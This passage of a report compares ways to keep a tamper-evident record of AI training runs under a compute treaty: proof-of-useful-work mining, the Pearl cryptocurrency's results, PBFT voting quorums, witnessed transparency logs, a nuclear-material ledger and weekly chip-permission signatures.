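The miner first hashes the new block together with X and Y, and uses the hash to generate two matrices of noise, U and V. The noise looks random but has a simple structure, because each matrix is a column multiplied by a row. Here the column (1, 2) and the row (1, 3) give U = [1 3; 2 6], and the column (2, 1) and the row (1, 1) give V = [2 2; 1 1]. Adding the noise turns X into [2 5; 5 10] and Y into [7 8; 8 9].

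Next, the miner multiplies the noisy matrices and keeps the running totals. For the top left entry it computes 2 × 7 = 14, then adds 5 × 8 to reach 54. The four entries produce eight running totals: 14, 54, 16, 61, 35, 115, 40 and 130. In a real multiplication, each running total is a small matrix, or tile, of perhaps 64 by 64 numbers. The miner hashes each tile and finds a block if a hash falls below the target. With tiles of that size, multiplying two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers gives the miner about 2.1 million chances to find a block.

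Finally, the miner removes the noise by subtracting the correction, XV + U(Y + V) = [35 39; 72 80], from the noisy product, [54 61; 115 130]. This leaves the product XY that the miner wanted, [19 22; 43 50].

The correction takes little computation because the noise U is a column multiplied by a row. To multiply U by the noisy Y, the miner first multiplies the row (1, 3) by that matrix, which gives (31, 35), and then multiplies the column by the result to get [31 35; 62 70]. This saves no multiplications on a two-by-two matrix. For 8,192 by 8,192 matrices with noise built from 64 columns and 64 rows, adding and removing the noise takes about 5 per cent as many multiplications as the main product.

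The miner hashes the running totals because the final answer would be too easy to fake. A cheat could choose matrices full of zeros, leaving only the noise matrices U and V, and get their product from one small calculation, (1, 3) times (2, 1), which is 5. No such shortcut is known for the running totals, so multiplying zeros earns no more tickets per hour than multiplying a model's weights.

The scheme meets the five requirements if that last point holds. The target sets the difficulty. The noise depends on the block, so work done for one block is useless for another. Other miners check only winning tickets, either by repeating the multiplication or by verifying a short proof that the winner attaches.

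Its security depends on Komargodski and Weinstein's unproven assumption that no algorithm can compute all the running totals for two random matrices with this structure much faster than the best known general methods. They expect a cheat to gain no significant advantage, but the formal assumption limits only how computing time grows with matrix size, so it would allow a speed-up by a constant factor. Even a small speed-up matters for a chain. If A found a way to produce tickets twice as fast and kept it secret, its 35 per cent of compute would give it 52 per cent of the hash power.

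In theory the overhead shrinks towards zero as the matrices grow. Komargodski and Weinstein tested five matrix multiplications of the sizes found in Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and their code took between 7.8 and 34.3 per cent longer than Nvidia's standard library. Their code ranged from 22 per cent slower to 32 per cent faster than vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

All of these tests used eight-bit whole numbers, which suit running finished models. Large training runs normally use numbers with fractional parts. With those, the noise would not cancel exactly, because the chip rounds the noisy product and the correction differently. Komargodski and Weinstein list this as an open problem. For now, the scheme can draw tickets from a model that answers users, but not from B's training run as B would normally run it.

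If somebody solved the problem and the overhead stayed the same, that overhead would add roughly $8 million to $34 million to the cost of a $100 million run consisting entirely of multiplications. Anchoring all of B's hashes in Bitcoin cost about $43 at 2016 prices.

### Training as the puzzle

Other designs use training itself as the work. They build on proof of learning, the replay method for audits, because it checks the steps of a run instead of the accuracy of the finished model. Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security, a 2024 paper, describes a scheme that feeds data from the new block into the training and has verifiers repeat randomly chosen stages. It proves that a miner out for profit would lose money by skipping any stage. But according to Cao and colleagues, the miners still race on one task, and one miner can steal another's model and pass it off as its own. Someone who arrives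 later also has to trust the verifiers' verdict.

Cao and colleagues designed *SEDULity* to improve on earlier schemes. Miners lock up deposits, and the protocol randomly assigns them tasks from a pool that customers have paid for. Each task consists of many short stages, and each stage gives the miner one chance to produce a valid block. Before a stage, the miner prepares a block that contains its identity and a hash of the current weights. A hash of that block determines the order in which the miner processes the training data. After the stage, the miner hashes the new weights together with the previous block's hash, and the block is valid if the result is below the target.

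A miner who changed anything in the block would have to train in a different order and would get different weights. This makes stolen and recycled models useless for mining. Everyone else checks a new block by downloading the data and the earlier weights and repeating the training stage.

That check is the main weakness, because honest miners stop training while they carry it out and an attacker doesn't. If blocks arrive every t_b seconds and a check takes t_v, the attacker's share of the computing power must stay below

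(t_b − t_v) / (2t_b − t_v).

Rewriting the chain takes half of the total computing power when checks are instant, but only a third when each check takes half the time between blocks. In the second case, A could rewrite the chain alone.

Cao and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of 1,000 equal miners. At the best setting, 86.8 per cent of the computation would have gone into new training, and the rest into checks and repeated work. In a typical setting, blocks arrived every 17.3 stages and most miners needed four stages to check one, so the formula gives a limit of about 43 per cent. The simulated miners did not train anything, and the software decided at random, with a set probability, whether each stage produced a block.

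In the paper, these settings apply to a ten-megabyte network that recognises handwritten digits. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B are 81,000 times larger. At the simulated connection speed of five megabytes a second, a miner would need 45 hours to download them before it could check one block. Faster connections would remove that delay, but the miner would still have to repeat the computation. Even if a stage were a single step of a 90-day run with 100,000 steps, a miner with 1,024 chips would need about 21 minutes to repeat it, so the formula would offer no protection on a chain with ten-minute blocks.

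The design also assumes that every miner who runs the same stage gets exactly the same weights. Cao and colleagues would handle this with uniform software or by comparing only the leading digits. They treat the matter as settled, but exact repetition has so far been slow or limited to small systems.

A frontier developer could not use the scheme for its own models because every miner would receive the developer's weights and data. The developer also could not choose to work on its own model, because the protocol assigns tasks at random so that miners work on different ones.

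Cao and colleagues also deal with verifiers who approve everything without checking it. Before each stage, the miner secretly picks a flag of 0, 1 or 2 (usually 0) that alters the order of the data. A verifier can discover the flag only by repeating the stage, and earns a bonus for reporting a 1 or a 2. With these flags, honest training is the most profitable strategy if the fine for cheating is at least 1/(2ᵃ − 1) of the task's fee, where a is the number of stages checked. If five stages are checked, a fine of about 3 per cent of the fee is enough. Such a fine works for a miner who cheats to save electricity, but it would hardly deter B, whose reason to cheat would be to hide its medical files.

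### What Pearl's miners computed

The matrix scheme has had a large trial outside the laboratory in Pearl, a cryptocurrency built on it that opened on 27 April 2026. *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026), published by the mining company Luxor, reports that Weinstein runs Pearl Research Labs, which built Pearl. On 15 May the cloud company Together AI began to sell access to one language model at a discount of more than 25 per cent, which it planned to recover from the value of Pearl coins. In the mining rush that followed, miners rented graphics cards for well under a dollar an hour. By one estimate an RTX 5090 earned almost $34 a day, although that figure halved within weeks.

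In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) measured how much AI computation the network was doing and found none. The network's hash power in early June matched that of about 320,000 RTX 3090 cards, which would draw 112 megawatts at 350 watts each. Both figures are estimates, because nobody counted the cards or measured their power use directly.

The evidence for "none" comes from the miners' software and from the protocol. Basu examined data on 8,012 mining machines and found that all had hardware that could run AI models, but the dominant mining program appeared to contain no code for running them. Basu checked by searching the readable text inside the program, so this finding is suggestive but not conclusive.

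Basu then wrote a separate miner that multiplied random matrices and connected it to a mining pool. The pool accepted 44 "shares" from the miner, which are near-solutions that show a miner is working. A rule against random matrices would be easy to evade. A statistical test can distinguish evenly spread random numbers from a model's weights, which cluster around zero, but a miner can draw random numbers that cluster in the same way.

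Rental prices for cheaper graphics cards rose 38 per cent, and the share of those cards in use rose from 57 to 94 per cent. The rental price of an RTX 3090 had been about 15 cents an hour for six months, then nearly doubled in the two weeks after the popular mining program came out on 15 May. The timing suggests that Pearl caused the increase, but there is no comparison group, and general demand for AI may have contributed. Basu's first version found that mining lost money on every type of card at a coin price of 21 cents, which made the rush to rent cards hard to explain. A revised version used a coin price of 76 cents and found that most cards roughly broke even.

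Philpot agrees with Basu on the main point, but says the cards were running AI models whose output nobody had asked for. Komargodski and Weinstein's own standard for useful work requires that somebody be willing to pay for it, and the mining fails that standard on either account. Basu's "none" is still too sweeping, because it extends a finding about the dominant program to every miner.

Pearl seems not to have answered Basu directly. Its best defence is probably the Together AI service, which has real customers. Philpot treats the service as proof that the design can work when there is demand. Basu objects that Together AI's own machines do that work and that coins merely subsidise the price, so the service is not evidence of what the other miners compute. Pearl's published plans include contracts under which customers would supply the matrices and pay for the results. Such contracts could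 show that somebody had ordered a computation, though a miner could place the order itself.

The closest thing to a reply from Pearl's side is a paper by Pass, which appeared five days after Basu's. In his model, companies that sell AI output and mine with the same computation should drive out those that only mine. Pure miners survive only if block rewards are worth several times as much as all the AI output sold (3.3 times with his example figures). Pearl's rewards were far below that level, yet pure mining seems to have dominated. One likely reason is that every chip in the model can find paying customers. Luxor's GPU sales expert said on a podcast that the cards best suited to Pearl lack the fast networking that large training clusters need and have little place in the AI rental market.

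### What a solution proves about a training run

Pearl's experience follows from the puzzle's design. A fair puzzle must give every matrix the same chance of winning, or miners would choose the easy ones. A valid solution therefore shows that somebody did a certain amount of multiplication after the previous block appeared, but it does not identify the model, the data or the purpose. The matrices could have come from a language model, a weather forecast or a random number generator.

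Knowing only the amount of computation could be useful. Suppose the five developers ran a chain with ten-minute blocks and mined with all their multiplications. The chain would produce 12,960 blocks in 90 days, and B would find about 3,240 of them. Chance would usually change B's count by less than 2 per cent, so the count would give a good estimate of B's total multiplication. To claim a large run that never happened, B would have to do as much work as a real one requires.

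But developers under a compute limit have more reason to hide runs than to invent them, and a secret run would earn tickets just as a declared one does. If A spent 40 per cent of its chips' time on a declared run and 5 per cent on a hidden one, the number of blocks it found would reflect its total computation but not how that computation was divided between runs. A could also leave the hidden run out of the mining. It would then find about 5 per cent fewer blocks than its chips could produce, but idle chips or repairs would cause the same kind of shortfall.

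A stricter rule could require the matrices in each winning ticket to match the developer's committed weights and data, which would make each new block a random spot check of a developer's training. But in most of a model's multiplications, one of the two matrices holds results from earlier layers, and confirming those results means repeating the earlier layers or demanding a proof that they were computed correctly. Either would bring back the slow checks that mining was supposed to replace. A developer could also throw away a winning ticket that came from work it wanted to hide. It would lose one block, but nobody else would know the ticket had existed.

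### Rewarding computation that a treaty limits

Pearl's supporters present cheaper AI as a benefit. For governments trying to restrain AI computing, the same effect would be a cost. Pass's model shows when it arises. Let e be the cost of one unit of computing, and let α be the number of units of combined work needed to produce as much AI output as one ordinary unit. Let θ be the value of the block rewards divided by the value of the AI output sold. If θ is larger than α − 1, the rewards more than cover the overhead, and for moderate values of θ competition pushes the price of AI output down to

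αe / (1 + θ).

With α at 1.3 and θ at 0.5, the price is 13 per cent below cost. Pass's main example assumes that a small percentage cut in price raises demand by about twice that percentage. Customers would then buy 33 per cent more AI output, and because of the overhead the chips would do 73 per cent more work than without the chain.

Pearl was far too small for this. Even when the coin's price peaked in late May, its miners earned only about $1.5 million a day, while Pass's example assumes sales of AI output worth $82 million a day. That puts θ at about 0.02, below the threshold of 0.3, so the model predicts no change in the price. Rental prices rose anyway. The main model assumes that the cost of computing stays fixed however many chips people use, but in the spring of 2026 the supply of cheap cards was evidently limited.

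Higher rental prices make it worthwhile to build more chips and keep old ones running, which could offset any help they give a treaty by discouraging other uses of the chips. Pearl gave owners of scattered cards with few AI customers a reason to run them day and night, and inspectors would have to add such cards to any register. From outside, a building full of mining hardware looks much like one with a hidden training run, since both draw steady power and send out little data.

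The developers could avoid the subsidy by running a chain without coins. But during a halt, a treaty can safely exempt mining only if the puzzle is useless. If training were the puzzle, the exemption would permit what the treaty was meant to stop. A useful puzzle would also be unsuitable for filling spare capacity, because a developer could solve it with the multiplications from a secret training run.

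## Voting quorums and witnessed logs in place of mining

Mining lets unknown participants keep a shared record, but few companies can train the largest models, and their governments know who they are. The five developers, A to E, could instead keep a permissioned record, giving each listed member a signing key and voting on every entry.

### Who belongs on the list

The parties may not agree on who gets a vote. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a list of chip owners could leave them out, while a list of developers could leave out the cloud companies they depend on. A state could also sponsor three laboratories and ask for a seat for each, which would be a form of Sybil attack, where one party poses as several to gain more votes.

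Newcomers need the existing members' approval to join. If admitting a sixth developer, F, takes four votes out of five, any two members can keep out a competitor. Four members acting together could expel the fifth, or admit allies until nobody else's vote mattered. Bitcoin has no membership list for a group to control, and if the developers mined their own chain the same way, F could join without anyone's approval.

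The rules can soften this by separating the right to file from the right to vote. If members must record any correctly signed notice, F can register its runs without a seat. F would still be unable to vote on changes to the rules.

Old keys are also a problem, because members will come and go over the decades. Someone who steals or buys four of the original five keys in 2045 could sign a false history of 2027 and show it to a newcomer. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden study this "long-range attack" in proof-of-stake systems, where participants vote in proportion to the coins they have locked up and the list of voters also changes. They prove that such a system is vulnerable if it relies only on ordinary hashes and signatures. The developers could protect their log by anchoring its latest hash in Bitcoin every week, since nobody could backdate the anchors for a false history.

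### Why one liar takes three honest members

Suppose only A, B and C vote, their messages are unsigned, and one voter may be lying. B tells A that its latest run was above the European threshold, but C tells A that B said "below". A cannot tell whether C is lying about B's message or B gave A and C different answers. A has to accept what B told it directly, because otherwise a lying C could overrule an honest B. For the same reason, C has to accept what B told it. So if B is the liar, A records "above" and C records "below".

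Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) use this argument in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* to show that three generals cannot withstand one traitor. With a fourth member, D, majority voting works. A, C and D tell each other what B said, and each takes the majority of the three reports. If B is honest, two true reports outvote one false one. If B is the liar, the other three are honest and all have the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

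More generally, withstanding f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 members. If a method let six members withstand two traitors, for example, three members could each simulate two of the six and so withstand one traitor, which is impossible.

Signatures remove this difficulty. C can no longer misreport what B said, because it would need B's signature on the false version. If B signs "above" for A and "below" for C, A and C will know that B is the traitor as soon as they compare messages.

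With signatures, agreement is possible even if most members are traitors. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on consensus research, explains a protocol that Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong published in 1983. The protocol tolerates any number t of traitors smaller than the number of members, and takes t + 1 rounds of messages. Members sign each message before passing it on, and a message arriving in round k counts only if it carries k different signatures. This stops a traitor from sending a second version to one honest member at the last moment, because a message needs t + 1 signatures by round t + 1, so at least one honest member has already signed it and sent it to everybody. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, an earlier paper by Dolev and Strong, proves that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer rounds.

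If three of the five developers might lie, the vote takes four rounds. Notices of training runs are rarely urgent, so each round could last six hours and the whole vote a day. But the guarantee depends on every message from an honest developer arriving within its round. If a damaged cable cut off A and B for two days, honest developers could end up with different records. An inspector who arrived later would also have to decide whose copy to believe.

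### How an entry becomes final

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol, usually called PBFT, that keeps honest members in agreement however late messages arrive, although delays can stop it from adding entries.

In exchange, PBFT needs 3f + 1 members even though they sign their messages. With n members and f possible traitors, the group cannot wait for more than n − f replies, because the traitors may never answer. But the members who haven't replied might be honest and have slow connections, in which case f of the replies received could come from traitors. The other n − 2f replies, which are honest, must outnumber those f, so n must be larger than 3f.

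A quorum is the number of members who must sign an entry to make it final. With five members, the quorum is four. Suppose E wants to file a notice and A is currently the leader, the member that proposes the order of entries.

1. E sends its signed notice to A. A gives it the next free number, 57, and sends the proposal to everyone.
2. Each member checks the signatures and makes sure that it has not already accepted a different entry 57 from this leader. It then tells all the others that it accepts the proposal. A member that can count four acceptances, including A's proposal and its own, knows that no other entry can get four under the same leader.
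3. That member announces that it is ready to commit. Once a member has four such announcements, entry 57 is final.

The second vote guards against a change of leader. Suppose D is the only member to have counted four acceptances when A's connection fails. If D treated the entry as final, the next leader might not know about it and could give number 57 to a different entry. The second vote makes an entry final only after four members have announced that they are ready to commit. A new leader must collect reports from four members before it starts, and at least three of them will have made that announcement. Unless all three are traitors, the new leader learns of the entry and has to keep it.

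If A ignores E's notice, E sends it to all the members. They forward it to A and replace A as leader if A still does nothing.

Voting takes very little computing. Castro and Liskov built a file server on PBFT and found it only 3 per cent slower than an ordinary one. Agreeing on one entry takes 40 short messages among five members and 480 among sixteen.

The two-day cable cut would do less harm here than on a mined chain, where C, D and E would lose the entries they had made. The cut would separate A and B from the other three, and with a quorum of four, neither group could add entries. Filings would wait for two days, but no final entry would change.

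### Three to contradict, two to halt

In a group of n members with a quorum of q, any two quorums share at least 2q − n members, so two contradictory entries can both become final only if at least that many members sign both. The log stops if n − q + 1 members stay silent. The table gives both numbers for five members.

| Quorum | Traitors needed for two contradictory entries | Silent members needed to halt the log |
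|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

With a quorum of four, A, B and C could sign one version of entry 57 with D and another with E if they kept D and E from comparing versions. A and B could not do this alone, but their 60 per cent of the hash power would let them rewrite a chain that the five developers mined.

The quorum is much easier to halt than mining. D and E have only 20 per cent of the compute between them, so if they stopped mining, blocks would arrive every twelve and a half minutes instead of every ten. When each member has one vote, D and E can stop the log completely by not voting. Any two members can also block a single entry by refusing to vote for it.

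If A and B block C's notice, C can still collect signed receipts from D and E. Two receipts are good evidence that C filed on time if at most one member might be lying. The treaty would need a rule that such receipts count.

Castro and Liskov note that members beyond 3f + 1 slow the system down without making it more resilient. By their measure, five members are no better than four, since both groups withstand one traitor. But a fifth member does help prevent contradictions. It takes two traitors to make a group of four with a quorum of three contradict itself, and three traitors if the group has five members and a quorum of four.

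Weighting votes by compute would be a mistake. Suppose an entry needs signatures from members with more than two-thirds of all compute. The members other than A have only 65 per cent, so A could halt the log by refusing to sign. A could also get contradictory entries accepted, even if every other member were honest, by signing one with B and E (68 per cent in total) and another with C and D (67 per cent).

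Adding states and independent bodies makes the log harder to halt and eventually harder to corrupt.

| Members | Quorum | Traitors needed for a contradiction | Silent members needed to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Five developers and two independent bodies | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Five developers and five states | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Five developers, five states and six independent bodies | 11 | 6 | 6 |

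Only the largest of these groups could withstand all five developers acting together.

These numbers depend on members failing independently. Castro and Liskov recommend that each computer have its own administrator, its own passwords and different software, so that one break-in or bug does not affect them all. A government that can give orders to several members is harder to guard against. If three of the developers and one of the states in the group of ten belong to the same country, that country has four votes. It can halt the log or, if it can also keep the other members from communicating, get a conflicting version approved.

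The parties could also require one named body in each of two rival countries to sign every entry. Both bodies would then have to sign both entries for the log to contradict itself, but either country could halt the log at any time by refusing to sign.

### What contradictory signatures prove

Suppose an inspector finds two versions of entry 57, one signed by A, B, C and D and the other by A, B, C and E. If both sets of signatures come from the same leader's term, A, B and C have broken the rules. Anyone with the list of public keys can check this later, even if they were offline when it happened. Mining leaves no comparable evidence, because two rival branches do not show which miners hid their blocks.

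The evidence is this clear only if the protocol preserves it. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (2020) compares several voting protocols and finds that the chance of proving who cheated depends on minor implementation details, even ones that do not affect security or speed. PBFT, for example, saves time by using authentication codes instead of full signatures in its normal messages. Two members share the key for each code, and either could have produced it, so it cannot prove to a third party who sent the message. A training-run log handles few entries, so it can use full signatures despite the extra time they take.

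An honest member may accept one entry 57 under leader A and a different one under leader B if A's proposal never got enough votes. When two versions come from different leaders' terms, the inspector also needs the messages that members exchanged when they changed leaders, so members should keep those messages.

Budish and colleagues call such evidence a "certificate of guilt". To punish attackers inside the protocol, honest members must also receive the certificate before the attackers can withdraw their deposits, and then agree on what to do next. Budish and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee this when messages may take arbitrarily long and attackers control at least a third of the votes. The attackers can keep two honest groups apart, let each confirm different entries, and sell their holdings before either group finds out.

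A deposit held outside the protocol would be harder to withdraw before a penalty is imposed. Each developer could place one with a bank that releases it only a year after the developer leaves the scheme. If there were proof that a developer had signed contradictory statements, an arbitrator could award its deposit to the other members, and the treaty could also take away its vote. An arbitrator could apply such a rule without understanding AI.

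A double signature does not show intent. On Ethereum, where voters lose part of their deposit for signing contradictory votes, many of those penalised had mistakenly run the same key on two machines. A stolen key would leave the same evidence. The treaty could make members liable for any double signature made with their keys, whatever the cause, with a much higher penalty if investigators found it was deliberate.

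Members who stay silent leave no signed evidence of misconduct. If D and E halt the log this way, they can blame the network, and the other members may be unable to prove otherwise. Ethereum fines voters for inactivity whatever the reason, which discourages deliberate silence but also penalises honest voters who lose their connection.

### A log with one keeper

A transparency log is simpler to run than a quorum because one operator keeps it and outsiders check that the operator only adds to it. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers.

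The operator arranges all the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root. The Merkle path from an entry to the root is its inclusion proof. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose a log has four entries. Hashing the first pair and the last pair together gives the root R₄. The operator then adds entries 5 and 6, whose combined hash is h₅₆, and the new root is

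R₆ = H(R₄, h₅₆).

A verifier who saved R₄ needs only h₅₆ from the operator to check this equation. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the equation would not hold for the saved R₄. Consistency proofs for most log sizes need a few more hashes, but a proof for a log of a million entries takes only about 20, or less than a kilobyte.

These proofs do not prevent equivocation. The operator could keep two logs, one with B's medical files in the opening record and one without, and show the first to C and the second to D. Every proof would check out because each log would be consistent with its own earlier versions. C and D would discover the fraud only by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove that the operator had kept two logs.

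Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof between them. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If four of five witnesses must sign, the operator needs at least three dishonest witnesses to maintain two conflicting logs, by the same arithmetic as for a quorum.

A witness does much less work than a voting member. It stores one root per log, never talks to the other witnesses and does not need to read the entries. A university or a small state could easily run one. The developers' governments could each run their own, so they would not have to trust the operator to show everyone the same log.

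The operator can still halt the log or leave out a filing, and the scheme has no procedure for replacing the operator, as PBFT does for its leader. A dishonest operator can also jam the log by sending one root to two witnesses and a different root to the other three. Neither root gets the four signatures it needs, because honest witnesses won't sign a root that conflicts with one they have already signed. The signed roots would show who was to blame, but the parties would have to agree on how to restart the log.

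### Certificate Transparency in practice

Certificate Transparency grew out of a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates. The intruders created a false certificate for Google's sites, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then designed public logs in which website owners could look for certificates they did not request. Chrome has required nearly all new public certificates to be logged since 2018, and the logs now hold billions of them.

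The system has caught serious misconduct. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created it during a test. Further searches found many more unauthorised test certificates. After other failures emerged, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether in 2018.

The logs have failed several times. In 2016, Google's Aviator log added some certificates later than its rules allowed, and Google stopped accepting new entries. In 2020, attackers broke into a server of DigiCert, another issuer, and may have had access to the signing key of its CT2 log. In 2021, a single wrong bit in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log meant its entries no longer matched the signed roots. Repairing the log would have required finding different data with the same hash, which nobody could do, so DigiCert retired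 it. Websites kept working because browsers accept several logs and certificates normally appear in more than one. A treaty should likewise have at least two logs, kept by different operators.

A log also helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare, which offers its customers a monitoring service, did not learn of them until September 2025.

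Another weakness is that browsers accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate, which the log returns immediately because issuers did not want to wait for it to update. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes an "omission attack", in which a log signs the promise but never adds the certificate. Monitors that search the log cannot detect the omission unless they know about the promise. Training runs last for months, so a developer can wait for a full inclusion proof against a root that witnesses have signed.

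Certificates are logged mainly because browsers reject those that are not. Developers would need a similar reason to log their training runs. In the scheme the UN Scientific Advisory Board described, compute providers would already check a developer's notice, so they could ask for an inclusion proof at the same time. This check would not affect a developer that trained on its own chips.

Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026) apply the same method to AI in *Aegon*, though to data licences rather than training runs. They propose a ledger of the licences under which AI companies use publishers' content. A broker keeps the ledger, signs its roots and supplies inclusion proofs. They chose this over a blockchain to avoid the overhead of consensus, and accept that everyone has to trust the broker. They also concede that a company could obtain a licence, leave a record that shows no violations and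 secretly copy the text into a separate training system.

### A ledger for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors face a similar task, since they must compare operators' records with material they can visit only occasionally. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, built SLAFKA, a prototype ledger for such records, with the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, an American research institute. It opened for demonstration in March 2020 with three fictional operators and three fictional regulators. According to the Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control*, membership is limited, and each facility can see only the material it holds or is about to receive.

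One of SLAFKA's main purposes is to match shipments with receipts. A power plant marks a batch of fuel as in transit to another site, and only that site can confirm its arrival. The receiver cannot change the recorded weight when confirming and must enter any difference as a separate measurement. Each time a batch moves or changes, its status returns to "unverified" until a regulator inspects it.

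This would suit a register of AI chips better than a log of training runs, because a chip sale has a seller and a buyer whose reports should agree, whereas usually only one party knows what happened in a training run. A chip that changed hands could also lose its verified status in the same way.

SLAFKA did not test voting among distrustful members, because only the computer that proposed a transaction had to approve it. The team left the question of who else should approve it for later research. The prototype used Hyperledger Fabric, a common framework for permissioned ledgers. At that time, Fabric's standard methods for ordering entries could tolerate members that crashed but not members that lied. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) warns that one dishonest member is enough to make such a system produce contradictory records, and proposes changes that would at least make it possible to prove which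 member was responsible. A treaty ledger should therefore use a protocol such as PBFT from the start.

### Weekly permission for chips

In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin suggests adding a trusted component to industrial AI chips that would let them run only if it received three signatures every week. All three would come from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The purpose is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

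The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not keep one company's chips running while stopping everyone else's. Buterin writes that the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, though this is optional. It would make it harder for the three bodies to secretly authorise a favoured army's chips during a pause, because anyone who saw the signatures could use them too.

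The proposal shows how the purpose of a vote should determine its quorum, although it would not record any training runs. Because all three bodies must sign, a false authorisation needs all three, and any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. That rule suits an emergency stop, but a log of training runs must keep working when one member objects, particularly if the entry concerns that member.

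Such a component would also have to resist tampering by the chip's owner. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each checking for permission separately, so that an attacker cannot succeed by disabling just one. Buterin calls his own idea a stopgap, because a computation that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

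### Four ways to keep the record

The table compares the designs for the five developers. The quorum needs four of the five members, and the witnessed log needs signatures from four of five witnesses. With any of these designs, inspectors would still have to check whether the entries were true and whether any runs were missing.

| | Chain mined by the developers | Anchoring in Bitcoin | Voting quorum | Witnessed log |
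|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | Owners of most of the mining power; A and B can break it together | Miners with most of Bitcoin's hash power | No more than two members may sign twice, and four must take part | No more than two witnesses may sign twice; the operator and four witnesses must take part |
| When an entry is final | Never strictly; about ten hours against A alone, if nobody adds chips | Never strictly; from an hour to about a week, depending on what a change is worth | When four members commit, normally within seconds | When four witnesses sign, normally within seconds |
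| Whether cheats can be identified | Not from the chain alone | A registered log prevents a developer from filing two versions; miners who rewrite blocks may stay unknown | At least three double signers, if members keep the right messages; silent members may escape blame | The operator, from two conflicting roots, and any witness that signed both |
| Openness to newcomers | Anyone with suitable chips can mine | Anyone can file or mine | Existing members decide who votes | The operator controls filing; anyone can offer to be a witness, but readers decide whose signature counts |
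| Running cost | About $50 million a year in chip time if each developer mines with 1 per cent of its chips | About $43 for a 90-day run at 2016 fees | Five secure servers and their staff | One secure server, a backup and five small witness machines |
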